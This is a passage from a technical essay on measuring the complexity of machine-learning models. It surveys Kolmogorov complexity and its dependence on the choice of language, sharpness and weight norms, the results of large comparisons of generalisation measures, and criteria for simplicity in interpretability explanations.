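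This assumes that U can take V's programs as they stand. Vitányi (2020), in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, describes a machine that runs a program only if it is written twice in a row. The machine can still compute anything computable, but it doubles every complexity, so no constant bounds the difference. Theorists exclude such machines by definition.

Because the constant does not depend on x, a 10,000-bit translator hardly matters for a string of a billion bits, but it can matter a great deal when comparing two particular hypotheses. If x is d bits simpler than y in U, switching to V could add up to c bits to x and remove up to c bits from y. The theorem therefore guarantees that the ranking stays the same only if d is greater than 2c, which is 20,000 bits for this translator. Any labelling of the 1,024 cases above can be written as a plain list, so the description lengths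 of two labellings differ by far less than that, and the theorem does not guarantee a single ranking among them.

### Two languages that disagree

A ranking by description length can reverse when the language changes. For example, in language A, the program 00 prints sixteen 0s and the program 01 prints sixteen 1s. A program that begins with 10 prints whatever sixteen bits come next. Language B has the same programs but flips the last eight bits before printing.

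| String | Shortest program in A | Shortest program in B |
|---|---|---|
| 0000000000000000 | 2 bits | 18 bits |
| 0000000011111111 | 18 bits | 2 bits |

Neither language can yet print strings of other lengths, but programs beginning with 11 are still unassigned. Both languages become general-purpose if they run any ordinary code that follows 11. Some of the 18-bit entries may then fall, but not below 3 bits, so the ranking stays reversed.

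The two languages also lead to opposite predictions. Suppose two learners, one using language A and the other language B, have each seen eight 0s and weight each program in their original small language by 2^(−length). The learner using A gives a probability of 99.8% to another 0, while the learner using B gives the same probability to a 1.

B may look contrived only because it was defined by adding a step to A's definition. Someone who started from B would define A as B with the last eight bits flipped. Nelson Goodman raised the same difficulty for ordinary language in his "new riddle of induction", since past observations always fit many patterns and one has to decide which to project into the future.

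We can also make any chosen string simple. For a long, irregular string x, we can define a language V in which the program 1 prints x, and 0 followed by any U-program runs that program. Then K_V(x) is 1, and the complexity of every other string is at most one bit greater than in U. Sterkenburg (2026) notes in *Solomonoff Induction* that the complexities per bit in two fixed languages converge as sequences get longer, but that if we fix the sequence first and then choose the languages, the difference between the complexities "can be literally anything". A researcher comparing two given functions is in the second situation.

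### Estimating a quantity that no program computes

Even after choosing a language, nobody can calculate K_U in general. Running every program up to the length of x and picking the shortest that prints x doesn't work, because some programs run forever and no general procedure identifies which ones.

No other method can compute K_U either. If some routine did, we could add a loop that goes through all strings in order and prints the first with a complexity of at least 1,000,000. If the routine and the loop take 10,000 bits and the number 1,000,000 takes another 20, the whole program is 10,020 bits long. This is a contradiction, because the program prints a string that no program shorter than 1,000,000 bits can print. A longer routine would lead to the same contradiction, because we could put a larger number into the loop.

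One can approximate K_U from above by running all the candidate programs for a limited time, noting the shortest that has printed x, and then allowing more time. The estimate eventually falls to the true value, but in general nobody can tell when it has. Vitányi shows that, for any time limit and any margin, the estimate will be too high by more than that margin for infinitely many strings. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) points out that the procedure is also far too slow to be useful.

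Researchers therefore use compressors such as gzip. A compressed file together with its decompressor is a program that prints the original, so its length is an upper bound on the complexity. How tight the bound is depends on which regularities the compressor can find. Lempel–Ziv methods, for instance, save space when passages recur, so they barely compress the digits of π, even though a short program can print them.

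Vitányi defends using compressors on natural data by explicitly assuming that such data contain mostly regularities a good compressor can find, and nothing like the digits of π. *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022) is more specific. Its estimates should be reasonable if the system that produced the data has very limited computing power, comparable to a machine with a fixed number of internal states, but not if the system is computationally powerful or likely to produce pseudo-random patterns. Anyone who runs a compressor on a neural network's outputs has to make a similar assumption about the network.

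For very short strings, some researchers instead estimate complexity by running many small Turing machines and counting how often each string appears. A theorem by Leonid Levin links the probability that a random program prints a string to the string's complexity, again up to a constant. Vitányi objects that the constant in the proof is much larger than 100 bits, while the complexities in these experiments are below about 20 bits.

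### Is the choice of language harmless?

Ming Li and Vitányi write in the standard textbook on the subject that Kolmogorov complexity provides an "objective and absolute definition" of simplicity. Those who think the choice of language does little harm usually point to long-run performance. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Solomonoff's method eventually succeeds "even for terrible choices" of the universal machine. For example, a learner that predicts 1s after eight 0s will be badly wrong about the ninth bit of an endless run of 0s, but it then drops the programs that failed and comes to predict 0s.

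This defence has limits. In practice samples are small, and Grünwald warns that the preferred hypothesis may then depend on arbitrary details of a programming language's syntax. Even in the long run, the agreement is only probabilistic. Sterkenburg notes that for any two versions of Solomonoff's predictor, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge.

The long-run guarantee also disappears when a computable method replaces the uncomputable one. Hilary Putnam's diagonal argument takes any computable predictor and builds a sequence by always choosing as the next bit one to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. The sequence is computable, yet the predictor never learns it. Two computable approximations to Solomonoff's method can fail on different sequences and need not come to agree. Sterkenburg reports that defenders therefore cannot both dismiss the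 choice of language by appealing to convergence and dismiss uncomputability by appealing to approximations.

### The language as an assumption about the world

*Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2016) examines an argument that many writings on the subject suggest: Solomonoff's predictors prefer simple continuations and are provably reliable, so a preference for simplicity leads to the truth. Sterkenburg replies with a theorem of Wood, Sunehag and Hutter about Bayesian predictors. A Bayesian predictor assigns prior weights to a list of possible data-generating processes and averages their predictions. A process is effective if a computer can approximate its probabilities from below. The theorem shows that Solomonoff's predictors, taken over all universal machines, are exactly the Bayesian predictors whose list contains every effective process and whose weights are also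 effective, so choosing a universal machine amounts to choosing a prior.

Restated in these terms, the argument is that predictors which assume an effective process are reliable if the process is effective. This is true but does not support Occam's razor, because any Bayesian predictor is reliable in the same sense if the true process is on its list, whatever positive weights it gives to the entries. The guarantee comes from including every effective process on the list. The bound on the total error is smaller when the true process has a short program, but which programs are short depends on the machine.

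The forum post *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* tries to derive the preference for simplicity from a weaker assumption, that our world is the output of a randomly chosen program on a universal machine. A weighting towards simple worlds follows, but the derivation still depends on a particular machine and a particular way of choosing programs at random. Sterkenburg points out that many other random inputs, in which 0 and 1 are not equally likely, generate the same set of predictors. Probability is then less directly linked to program length, but the predictors remain reliable.

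Solomonoff long regarded the dependence on a machine as a serious flaw and looked for an objective choice of machine. He later accepted the choice as an unavoidable way of putting prior information into the method. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to define a version that does not depend on the machine, but concluded that the dependence cannot be removed completely.

Some machine-learning researchers describe a compressor-based measure as a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, including in studies of whether neural networks favour simple functions. Sterkenburg points out that any computable prediction method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's ideal method under some choice of universal machine, so counting as an approximation is no evidence that a method is good. Sterkenburg thinks researchers would do better to ask what their particular measure favours and for which kinds of data that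 is appropriate.

### Simplicity as a record of past success

Bonk (2023), in *Functionspaces, simplicity and curve fitting*, offers an account of where people's judgements of simplicity come from. On this view, scientists find a family of functions simple to the extent that it has often worked before. Straight lines seem simple because every quantitative science has used them successfully. Electrical engineers find sines and cosines simple because these functions have served them well for oscillations. Parameter counts miss such differences. Biologists have compared two formulas for the growth of female salmon,

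L∞(1 − e^(−k(t − t₀))) and L∞e^(−e^(−k(t − t₀))),

which have the same parameters but do not strike people as equally simple.

Bonk measures simplicity with an index between 0 and 1, where 1 is the simplest. One first chooses a basis, a set of building-block functions used to construct other functions, and gives each building block an index based on its past success. The index of a sum of building blocks is at most the product of their indices. If x has an index of 0.5 and x² has an index of 0.2, then x + x² has an index of at most 0.1. A function's index depends on the basis. The sine function is a building block in a Fourier basis, which consists of sines and cosines, but in a basis of powers of x it requires an infinite series and gets an index of 0. Bonk accepts this and concludes that powers of x are the wrong basis for data that a sine describes well.

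Bonk leaves algorithmic complexity aside, but his approach is compatible with it. He suggests measuring complexity by the negative logarithm of the index, and the same formula converts a probability into a code length. If the index reflects how often a family has succeeded, families with a good record get short codes. One could then use his account to choose a language in which the things that have worked before have short descriptions.

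Bonk's account also gives simplicity some value as evidence, though only by relying on induction. A simpler family is more likely to be right because it has been right more often in similar cases. Bonk grants that this raises the old problem of justifying induction, but argues that anyone who accepts inductive reasoning has no separate reason to doubt simplicity. On this account, judgements of simplicity can differ between fields and change over time. They also have little basis when nobody has used a function before, which may well be true of the function a newly trained network computes. Strict counting would give such a function an index of zero, so Bonk recommends an arbitrary small number instead.

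## Measures taken from trained networks, and why none is universal

Researchers can measure more about a trained network than the function it computes. They can add up its weights, disturb them, or retrain the network on altered data and see how far its predictions move. They designed most of these measures to track the generalisation gap, so that among networks that fit their training data equally well, the one with the lowest value should predict new data best.

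### Weight norms and sharpness

A weight norm measures the overall size of a network's weights as one number, such as the sum of their squares. Penalising this sum during training often improves predictions, which makes it a natural candidate for a measure of complexity. Sharpness, which also depends on the training data, is high if a small change to the weights raises the training loss a lot, and low if the network is at a flat minimum, where small changes barely raise the loss. In 1997, Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber argued for flat minima on the basis of description length, because weights that can vary without harm can be stated with fewer digits.

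*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed that both numbers can change in a ReLU network while the function stays the same. ReLU networks replace tanh with max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into 0. Multiplying z by a positive number α therefore multiplies the result by α. If a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias are multiplied by α and its outgoing weights are divided by α, the network's outputs don't change.

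The smallest such network is f(x) = v·max(0, ux). If it is trained on the single point x = 1, y = 1, the loss for positive u is (uv − 1)², which is zero whenever uv = 1. A common definition of sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. This eigenvalue is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most, and at these minima it equals 2(u² + v²).

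At u = v = 1, the curvature is 2 along each weight and the sharpness is 4. Multiplying u by 10 and dividing v by 10 leaves the function unchanged, because 0.1·max(0, 10x) = max(0, x). But the curvature along u falls by a factor of 100, to 0.02, and the curvature along v rises by the same factor, to 200. Adding 0.01 to v now raises the loss to 0.01, compared with 0.0001 before the rescaling.

| u | v | Function | Sum of squared weights | Sharpness |
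|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | max(0, x) | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.1 | max(0, x) | 100.01 | 200.02 |
| 100 | 0.01 | max(0, x) | 10,000.0001 | 20,000.0002 |

Dinh and colleagues prove that the same trick can make almost any minimum of a ReLU network arbitrarily sharp. Other definitions of sharpness have related problems. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber measured the volume of the connected region around a minimum where the loss stays low. In the example, this region is a strip along the curve uv = 1 with infinite area. The same holds for every minimum of such a network with non-zero layers, so they all count as equally flat. Another definition uses the highest loss within a fixed distance of the minimum. In the last row of the table, a step of 0.01 is enough to set v to zero, after which the network no longer computes the same function.

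Measuring the function directly, by how steeply its output changes with its input, only partly solves the problem because, as Dinh and colleagues point out, the slope depends on how the inputs were preprocessed. They show that flatness cannot explain why some minima generalise better than others unless we also explain why a particular way of writing the network is the relevant one. They do not deny that the flat minima found by ordinary training often generalise better than the sharp ones.

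According to *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017), the norm of a linear predictor determines its sharpness, but two networks with several layers can have the same norm and drastically different sharpness. Depth alone can cause this difference, as an example in *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (2024) shows. If L numbers all equal to 1 are multiplied together, their product is 1 for any L, but the sharpness of the product is L − 1.

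Some measures are designed to be unaffected by rescaling. The path norm is the product of the squared weights along each path from an input to an output, summed over all such paths. For the network in the table it is u²v², which is 1 in every row.

### The local learning coefficient

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory deals with models in which many parameter settings give the same function. It measures complexity with the learning coefficient, and in 2023 Edmund Lau and colleagues proposed a local version for individual trained networks. This version depends on the trained weights, the loss and the data. Let V(ε) be the volume of the region around the trained weights where the loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks roughly like ε^λ, and the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient.

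For an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum with d parameters, λ is d/2. Directions in which the loss stays flat lower λ. The two-weight network above has λ = ½ instead of 1, because the loss rises across the curve uv = 1 but stays flat along it. Rescaling the layers multiplies the volumes by a constant but does not change the exponent, so λ is ½ in every row of the table. Measuring volume only near the trained weights also avoids the infinite volumes.

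The coefficient still depends on how one writes the model. Suppose the model is a line through the origin with slope w, and the loss is w², so the best slope is 0. The values of w with a loss below ε form an interval of length proportional to ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. If we write the slope as s³ instead, the class contains the same lines, but the loss is s⁶ and the interval's length is proportional to ε^(1/6). The same function now has λ = 1/6. A smooth change of parameter with a smooth inverse would leave λ unchanged, but the inverse here is the cube root, which is not smooth at zero.

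Nobody can compute λ exactly for real networks, so researchers estimate it by taking noisy steps around the trained weights and recording how much the loss rises. Watanabe's theorem linking λ to prediction error concerns Bayesian prediction, which averages over many settings of the weights, not the single setting that gradient descent returns.

### Forty measures and ten thousand networks

Until 2019, researchers who proposed a new measure usually tested it on only a few networks. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) ran the first large comparison in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They varied seven settings chosen before training, including depth, width and learning rate, and gave each three values. They then trained a network on small photographs for each of the 2,187 combinations. Repeats and a second dataset, of house numbers, brought the total above 10,000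 networks. They aimed to stop every run at the same training loss, because differences in loss would otherwise have helped to predict the generalization gap.

Kendall's τ scores a measure by whether, in each pair of networks, the one with the higher value also has the larger generalisation gap. It is 1 if every pair is in the right order, −1 if every pair is in the wrong order and about 0 for guessing. A measure that tracked depth perfectly and otherwise guessed would still reach a τ of 0.36. A second score was therefore computed from small groups of networks that differed in only one setting, and averaged over the seven settings. A measure that tracks only depth gets 0.11 on this score.

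| Measure | τ over all pairs | Average over single settings |
|---|---|---|
| Bound based on layers' spectral norms | −0.54 | −0.43 |
| Distance of weights from starting values | −0.26 | −0.34 |
| VC-dimension bound | −0.25 | −0.15 |
| Number of parameters | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| Size of all weights | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Variance of gradients at end of training | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 |
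| Sharpness, scaled to the size of each weight | 0.48 | 0.52 |

The parameter count scored below zero because the larger networks tended to have smaller gaps. The bound in the top row, which uses the factor by which each layer can stretch its input, did even worse, although theorists had proved that low values guarantee a small gap. A proven guarantee can still be useless for ranking if it is far too loose. The best measure was a version of sharpness that disturbs each weight in proportion to its size. Its second score was slightly better than the 0.49 for the true gap with random noise of two percentage points added.

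Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected to averaging a measure's results across settings. They argued that a measure meant to explain generalisation should predict the effects of both width and depth, and that an average can hide a failure on one of them. They tested 24 of the measures by their worst case. Each test compared two combinations of settings that differed in one respect, such as two layers against three, with ten training runs of each. They counted how often the measure predicted the wrong direction of change in the generalisation gap. After leaving out tests in which the gap hardly changed, they still had over 1.6 million pairs of networks.

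Each of the 24 measures had at least one test in which it was wrong every time. Most did well when only the amount of training data changed, although some norm-based bounds rose with more data in small networks while the generalisation gap fell. When depth changed, many measures failed in most tests. The effect of width was hard to study because only 328 of about 4,000 tests showed a change in the gap large enough to distinguish from noise. Rejecting a measure for one failure is strict if the aim is a rough ranking of similar networks, but fair if the measure is supposed to explain what makes networks generalise.

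Later work found that a measure can fail even when generalisation hardly changes. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained a standard image network on pictures of clothing and varied only the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, or its learning rate. With one optimiser, the path norm started at about 100,000 and fell steadily as they added training data. With another, it was around 0.1 and moved up and down. When they cut the second optimiser's learning rate to a tenth, the norm started above 100,000 and fell by four orders of magnitude. The test error was nearly the same in all three cases, so the path norm was unreliable even though rescaling does not affect it.

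A measure can also be too stable. Zhang and Louis examined a PAC-Bayes measure, which depends on how much random noise can be added to the weights before the training error rises. The choice of optimiser had little effect on it, but its values were almost the same for handwritten digits, clothing and photographs, even though the networks made far more errors on photographs. The measure that did best in their tests, which Louis helped to devise, uses the probability that a network with random weights fits the training data. It put the three datasets in the right order, but it cannot reflect any difference that training makes because it does not take the training procedure into account.

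### Effective degrees of freedom

Statisticians have long measured a model's complexity by how closely its predictions follow the data. One way is to change the observed value of one training case slightly, refit the model and measure how far its prediction for that case moves. The sum of these movements over all cases is the model's generalised degrees of freedom, which the statistician Jianming Ye introduced in 1998.

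With the four points from the first section, raising one value by 1 raises the fitted constant by ¼, so the total over the four points is 1. For the straight line, the fitted values at the four points rise by 0.7, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.7 when their own data values are raised by 1, which gives a total of 2. The cubic passes through every point, so each fitted value rises by 1 and the total is 4. For these three fits, the total equals the number of parameters. The network with a million hidden units and an all-zero start has 1 degree of freedom, because it always returns the average of the data.

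Zhou and Landsittel (2026), in *Measuring Neural Network Complexity via Effective Degrees of Freedom*, adapted the method to yes-or-no outcomes, which cannot be changed by a small amount. They flipped a tenth of the labels, retrained the network and recorded its predictions, then repeated this with a different tenth until every label had been flipped once. After 100 such rounds, they fitted a line for each case relating its prediction to its label, and added up the slopes across all cases. They compared the result with an older estimate, which subtracts a network's fit to held-out data from its fit to the training data.

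In one set of simulations, the labels were unrelated to the inputs, so the networks could only fit noise. The table gives some results for 200 cases and ten hidden units, with the weakest weight penalty tested.

| Inputs | Parameters | Generalised degrees of freedom | Held-out estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 yes-or-no | 41 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| 2 continuous | 41 | 39.1 | 57.4 |
| 8 yes-or-no | 101 | 124.2 | 272.4 |
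| 8 continuous | 101 | 178.4 | 403.6 |

Two yes-or-no inputs have only four combinations, so the network can make at most four different predictions, and both estimates reflect this. In the last row the held-out estimate is twice the number of cases, which makes little sense as a count of what the network extracted from them. The estimates followed the same pattern with real data on 189 births. They were 9.3 and 8.8 for a network that used only the mother's weight and her history of premature labour, but 125 and 270 for one that used all eight predictors. Zhou and Landsittel conclude that generalised degrees of freedom are more robust because they do not assume that the model describes the data correctly.

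However, the number depends on the data. With ten inputs, ten hidden units and 1,000 cases, it was about 100 higher when a network of the same form had generated the labels than when the labels were random. It is therefore a property of a training process applied to a dataset, rather than a property of a function. It also takes a lot of computation. Each estimate in the table took 1,000 rounds of retraining, which is easy with ten hidden units but not feasible for a large language model.

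### Similarity of features

Allerbo and Schön (2026), in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, start from the observation that a model is constrained if it has to treat different inputs alike. They describe each input x by a list of features φ(x). For a straight line the features are 1 and x. For a neural network they are the rates at which the output changes with each weight, so two inputs have similar features if adjusting the weights for one also shifts the output for the other. Feature-similarity complexity is

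FC = 1 − E[cos² of the angle between φ(x) and φ(x′)],

where E is the average over pairs of inputs. It is 0 if all the feature lists point in the same direction and 1 if they are all at right angles.

For the constant, the only feature is 1, so the complexity is 0. For a line and the inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3, the six values of cos² average 0.58, which gives a complexity of 0.42. In the version of polynomial regression that Allerbo and Schön analyse, moving from a line to a cubic cubes each of the six values. Numbers between 0 and 1 shrink when cubed, so the complexity rises to 0.61. Allerbo and Schön prove that the complexity always rises with the degree of the polynomial, and also with each new split in a decision tree. For networks, whose features change as the weights do, they average the complexity over training and give more weight to the steps that reduced the loss most.

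They used the measure to re-examine double descent, the pattern in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as models grow. When they plotted test error against the new measure, the second fall remained for random forests, which average many decision trees. It disappeared for small neural networks, because the largest networks had lower complexity than the medium-sized ones. These networks had one hidden layer and learned from 1,000 images of 8 × 8 pixels, so the result may not carry over to larger networks.

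Allerbo and Schön say that they measure the model, not the learned function. For polynomials, a penalty on large coefficients therefore doesn't change the complexity. Wilson's penalized high-degree polynomial, which returns a straight line when the data lie on one, is as complex by this measure as the same polynomial without the penalty. For neural networks, the features depend on the trained weights, so the measure has the rescaling problem too. For example, the network v·max(0, ux + c) with u = v = 1 and c = 0 has a complexity of 0.07 at the inputs 1 and 2. Multiplying u and c by ten and dividing v by ten leaves the function unchanged but lowers the complexity to below 0.0001.

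### Sensitivity and derivatives

Other researchers judge a function by how much its output changes as they move from one input to another. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, object that this confuses complicated functions with large ones. The line 10x changes ten times as fast as sin x ever does, but few people would call it more complex. For functions of one variable they propose

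complexity = d · M_d / (M₀ + M₁ + … + M_d),

where M_k is the size of the k-th derivative and d is the order of the highest one. A function scores high if it has high-order derivatives and these are large compared with the others.

If M_k is the largest absolute value of the kth derivative between 0 and 3, and d is the order of the highest derivative that is nonzero somewhere, the constant from the first section scores 0, the line 0.24 and the cubic 0.65. The definition does not extend well to networks. A tanh network generally has nonzero derivatives of every order, so d has no finite value. A ReLU network consists of straight pieces, so every derivative above the first is zero away from the corners.

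Chang and colleagues use the definition only as motivation, because they cannot obtain the derivatives of a large image model. Instead, they split images into coarse, gradual variation and fine detail. They gradually blend the coarse part of one image into another, record how much the output changes, and do the same with the fine detail. Their measure is the ratio of the two sensitivities, and a high ratio counts as simple. They tested it on CLIP models, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions. As they made the hidden units of one model smoother, the ratio rose from 1.59 to 2.42, while an older measure of overall sensitivity stayed at about 0.31. In a deeper model, the ratio rose less regularly. The test shows that the ratio responds to smoothness, but it assumes that smoother units make a model simpler. The ratio also needs inputs with coarse and fine structure, which the eight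 predictors in the birth data do not have.

### The case against a universal definition

On the three curves from the first section, all these measures agree.

| Curve | Parameters | Degrees of freedom | Feature similarity | Derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Line | 2 | 2 | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| Cubic | 4 | 4 | 0.61 | 0.65 |

The agreement depends on the units. If we record x in centimetres instead of millimetres, every x-value shrinks to a tenth. The fitted line makes the same predictions and still has two degrees of freedom, but its feature-similarity complexity drops from 0.42 to 0.03 and its derivative-based complexity rises from 0.24 to 0.76. Measures can also rank two models in opposite orders. Allerbo and Schön fitted two smooth curves to the same data. The curve fitted with a more flexible method and a heavier penalty was more complex by their measure but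 simpler by effective degrees of freedom.

One reason no measure is universal is that the measures apply to different objects. VC dimension, for example, describes a class of rules. The rule "always negative" belongs to a class that contains nothing else, which has a VC dimension of 0, and also to the class of all possible rules, which has an infinite VC dimension if there are infinitely many inputs. VC dimension therefore cannot be a property of the rule alone. Dinh and colleagues similarly proved that sharpness can differ between networks that compute the same function, so it cannot be a property of the function.

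A general proof also shows that complexity depends on an encoding. Suppose a measure of complexity stayed the same under every one-to-one relabelling of the objects it applies to. For any two objects, some relabelling swaps them, so the measure would give every object the same value. A measure that ranks some objects as more complex than others must therefore stay the same under some relabellings and change under others. Languages A and B in the previous section differ by one such relabelling. The invariance theorem limits the effect of the choice of language on Kolmogorov complexity to a constant. Provably, no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity, but this is not an objection to computable measures.

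Zhang and Louis report that *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) proves that no bound on the error of very flexible models is tight in every case. The eight-case example used earlier for the no-free-lunch theorems suggests why. Any measure computed from a network and the six known labels has the same value whether the network's predictions for the other two cases are right or wrong.

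The large comparisons, by contrast, do not rule out a better measure, because they cover only a few dozen measures and mostly small networks that classify images. The result on tight bounds implies that a better measure would have to draw on assumptions about the data or the training procedure. But nobody has shown that a measure with sensible assumptions cannot predict the gap for the networks people train in practice.

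The evidence suggests that different purposes need different measures, though this has not been proved. When Chang and colleagues made one of their CLIP models smoother, its average accuracy on three sets of ordinary photographs rose from 90.7% to 92.1%, but its accuracy under one standard attack, which alters images slightly to cause errors, fell from 41% to 27%. Anyone who wanted to rate a degree of simplicity with a single number would first have to decide which of these tasks matters.

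A defender of complexity measures can accept all of this and reply that a measure only has to suit a stated purpose. The VC dimension is the right quantity for guarantees that hold for every distribution. Degrees of freedom indicate how much the training error understates a model's prediction error. Even sharpness, which can differ between networks that compute the same function, is useful for studying gradient descent. Gradient descent with step size η cannot settle at a minimum whose sharpness is above 2/η. When η is 0.05 the limit is 40, so gradient descent can stay at the first minimum in the table of rescaled networks but not at the second, even though both networks compute the same function.

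Anyone who states a measure's purpose also has to state where the measure stops working. Dziugaite and colleagues illustrate this with support vector machines, which separate two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin. When this method has learned the weights, a small norm corresponds to a wide margin and guarantees a low error. But doubling the weights afterwards doubles the norm without changing any predictions. The norm is informative only because of how the method chose the weights, so anyone who uses it to compare two classifiers has to know that both came from that method.

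## The case for and against judging explanations by simplicity

Given two explanations of the same trained network, many researchers would choose the shorter one. Measuring the network's complexity doesn't show whether this is wise, because even an enormous network can have a short explanation. For example, one sentence is enough to explain a million-unit network whose weights are all zero. Most of the debate about simple explanations comes from mechanistic interpretability, which explains networks by identifying the internal parts and causal steps that produce their behaviour.

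### The Explanatory Virtues Framework

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) set out criteria for choosing between competing explanations of a network, partly because two research teams had explained the same kind of network by incompatible mechanisms. To qualify, an explanation must concern the network itself, refer to parts that exist in it, trace causes step by step and make predictions that could turn out to be false. Ayonrinde and Jaburi then compare the qualifying explanations by their virtues, which they define as properties that reliably indicate truth. They take these virtues from four accounts of explanation in the philosophy of science.

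In the Bayesian account, an explanation's accuracy is the probability it gives to the observed data. Its precision is the average log-probability that the data would have if the explanation were correct, so explanations that rule out more are more precise. One that leaves eight equally likely outcomes has a precision of −3 bits, and one that leaves two has a precision of −1 bit. Precision is close to what Dubova and colleagues call parsimony by constraints, so the account includes one kind of simplicity under a different name. Co-explanation is the extent to which an explanation links observations together. Suppose an explanation gives each of two events a probability of ½ but implies that they always occur together. The probability of both is then ½ instead of the ¼ it would be if they were independent, a gain of one bit. The account also includes how probable the explanation was before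 anyone saw the data.

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn listed accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness as criteria for a good explanation. An explanation is fruitful if it succeeds with data that nobody had when it was devised. Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim's nomological account favours explanations that appeal to general laws.

The physicist David Deutsch adds that a good explanation is hard to vary. In Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter misses her daughter, but other gods with other quarrels would explain winter equally well. The tilt of the Earth's axis is much harder to replace, because every detail contributes to the prediction that the two hemispheres have opposite seasons. Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn this into a formula. An explanation E is hard to vary if no small edit to it increases

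hv(E) = log(accuracy of E) − k(E),

where k is some measure of complexity. In other words, E is a local maximum of this function.

If k is a length in bits and the logarithm has base 2, hv is the negative of the two-part description length. We can therefore reuse the example of the 1,024 cases, this time treating the labels as a network's outputs.

| Explanation of the outputs | k, in bits | Log accuracy | hv |
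|---|---|---|---|
| One switch at 600, 20 exceptions | 21 | −211 | −232 |
| One switch at 601, 21 exceptions | 21 | −221 | −242 |
| Three switches, 19 exceptions | 41 | −201 | −242 |
| No switch, 428 exceptions | 11 | −4,291 | −4,302 |

The rule with one switch scores lower if the switch is moved or deleted, or if a pair of switches is added to cover one exception, so it is hard to vary with respect to these edits. The rule with 41 switches and no exceptions is not hard to vary, because removing two of its switches raises its score from −432 to −422.

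Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider simplicity, hard-to-varyness and fruitfulness the most important virtues for choosing between explanations. The first two require a measure of complexity, and they call the right measure for interpretability "currently an open question". They discuss three candidates: parsimony, the number of entities an explanation posits; conciseness, its description length given some background theory; and its Kolmogorov complexity.

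Parsimony, which counts an explanation's parts, and conciseness, which measures the length of its description, can rank explanations differently. An explanation with two parts that each take a page to describe is more parsimonious but less concise than one with ten parts that are each a single logic gate. Ayonrinde and Jaburi object that parsimony treats intricate and trivial entities alike, and that it is often unclear what counts as an entity. Description length and Kolmogorov complexity avoid counting entities but depend on the language used for the description. Existing methods also measure simplicity in different ways. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activity as a combination of a few features, usually rely on a count, while the compact-proofs method relies on the computation needed to check a proof.

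### Listing every weight

Every network has a perfectly accurate explanation, which consists of all its weights and, for any input, every step of the calculation that leads to the output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this trace the straightforward explanation. It meets all their conditions for a valid explanation and scores as well as possible on accuracy and precision. But it is no shorter than the network, treats every input separately and contains no general principle. It is also easy to vary, because small changes to single weights usually don't affect performance.

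Accuracy cannot be the only standard for judging explanations. No explanation of a model is more accurate than a full list of its parameters, yet almost everyone regards such a list as a poor explanation. The largest language model in the experiments described below has 410 million parameters. Someone reading one per second without a break would need 13 years to finish, and would probably still be unable to say how the model predicts which name comes next in a sentence.

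This is a strong argument for valuing simplicity, but it does not show that simplicity indicates truth, as a virtue must under Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition. The list of weights is true but not useful to a reader, and a longer explanation with a clear structure might be more useful than the shortest one. Another of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's examples, from Wojtowicz and DeDeo, comes closer to linking simplicity with truth. Conspiracy theories often account for more odd facts than the official story does, and connect them better, but only with a great many ad hoc assumptions. Here the complexity does seem to count against the theory's truth.

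### Finding any algorithm in any network

A more technical argument for simplicity concerns how an algorithm must match the network it explains. Many researchers define this match by causal abstraction, which requires the algorithm's intermediate results to correspond to parts of the network. Changing one of those parts must also have the same effect as changing the corresponding result.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use a task with two pairs of objects. The correct answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" otherwise. One algorithm checks the first pair, checks the second pair and compares the results. In their small hand-written network, two hidden units compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). The two values are equal exactly when the first pair matches, so together they can represent the result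 of the first check.

Researchers can test this by running the network on a matching first pair and a differing second pair, for which the answer is "no". They then replace the values of the two units with the values those units take when the first pair differs. According to the algorithm, neither pair now matches, so the output should change to "yes". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network gives the algorithm's answer.

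Networks that learn the task by gradient descent rarely have such tidy units. Geiger and other colleagues had found the algorithm in one such network only after rotating the activations in a layer, which replaces each activation with a weighted sum of the layer's activations. A function that translates activations into another form is called an alignment map, and a rotation is a linear alignment map.

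Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the alignment map can be any invertible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task can then be perfectly aligned with any network that performs the task, provided that

- the possible inputs can be numbered, as texts and digital images can;
- different inputs produce different activations in every layer;
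- in every layer, some activations lead to each possible output;
- the network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's steps in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.

The theorem covers the swaps researchers normally test, which use values from actual inputs or from other such swaps. Sutter and colleagues think the theorem's conditions are reasonable, though they acknowledge that the condition on outputs can fail. For example, they prove that transformers, the networks behind most language models, almost surely keep all inputs distinct when their weights are random, ignoring rounding.

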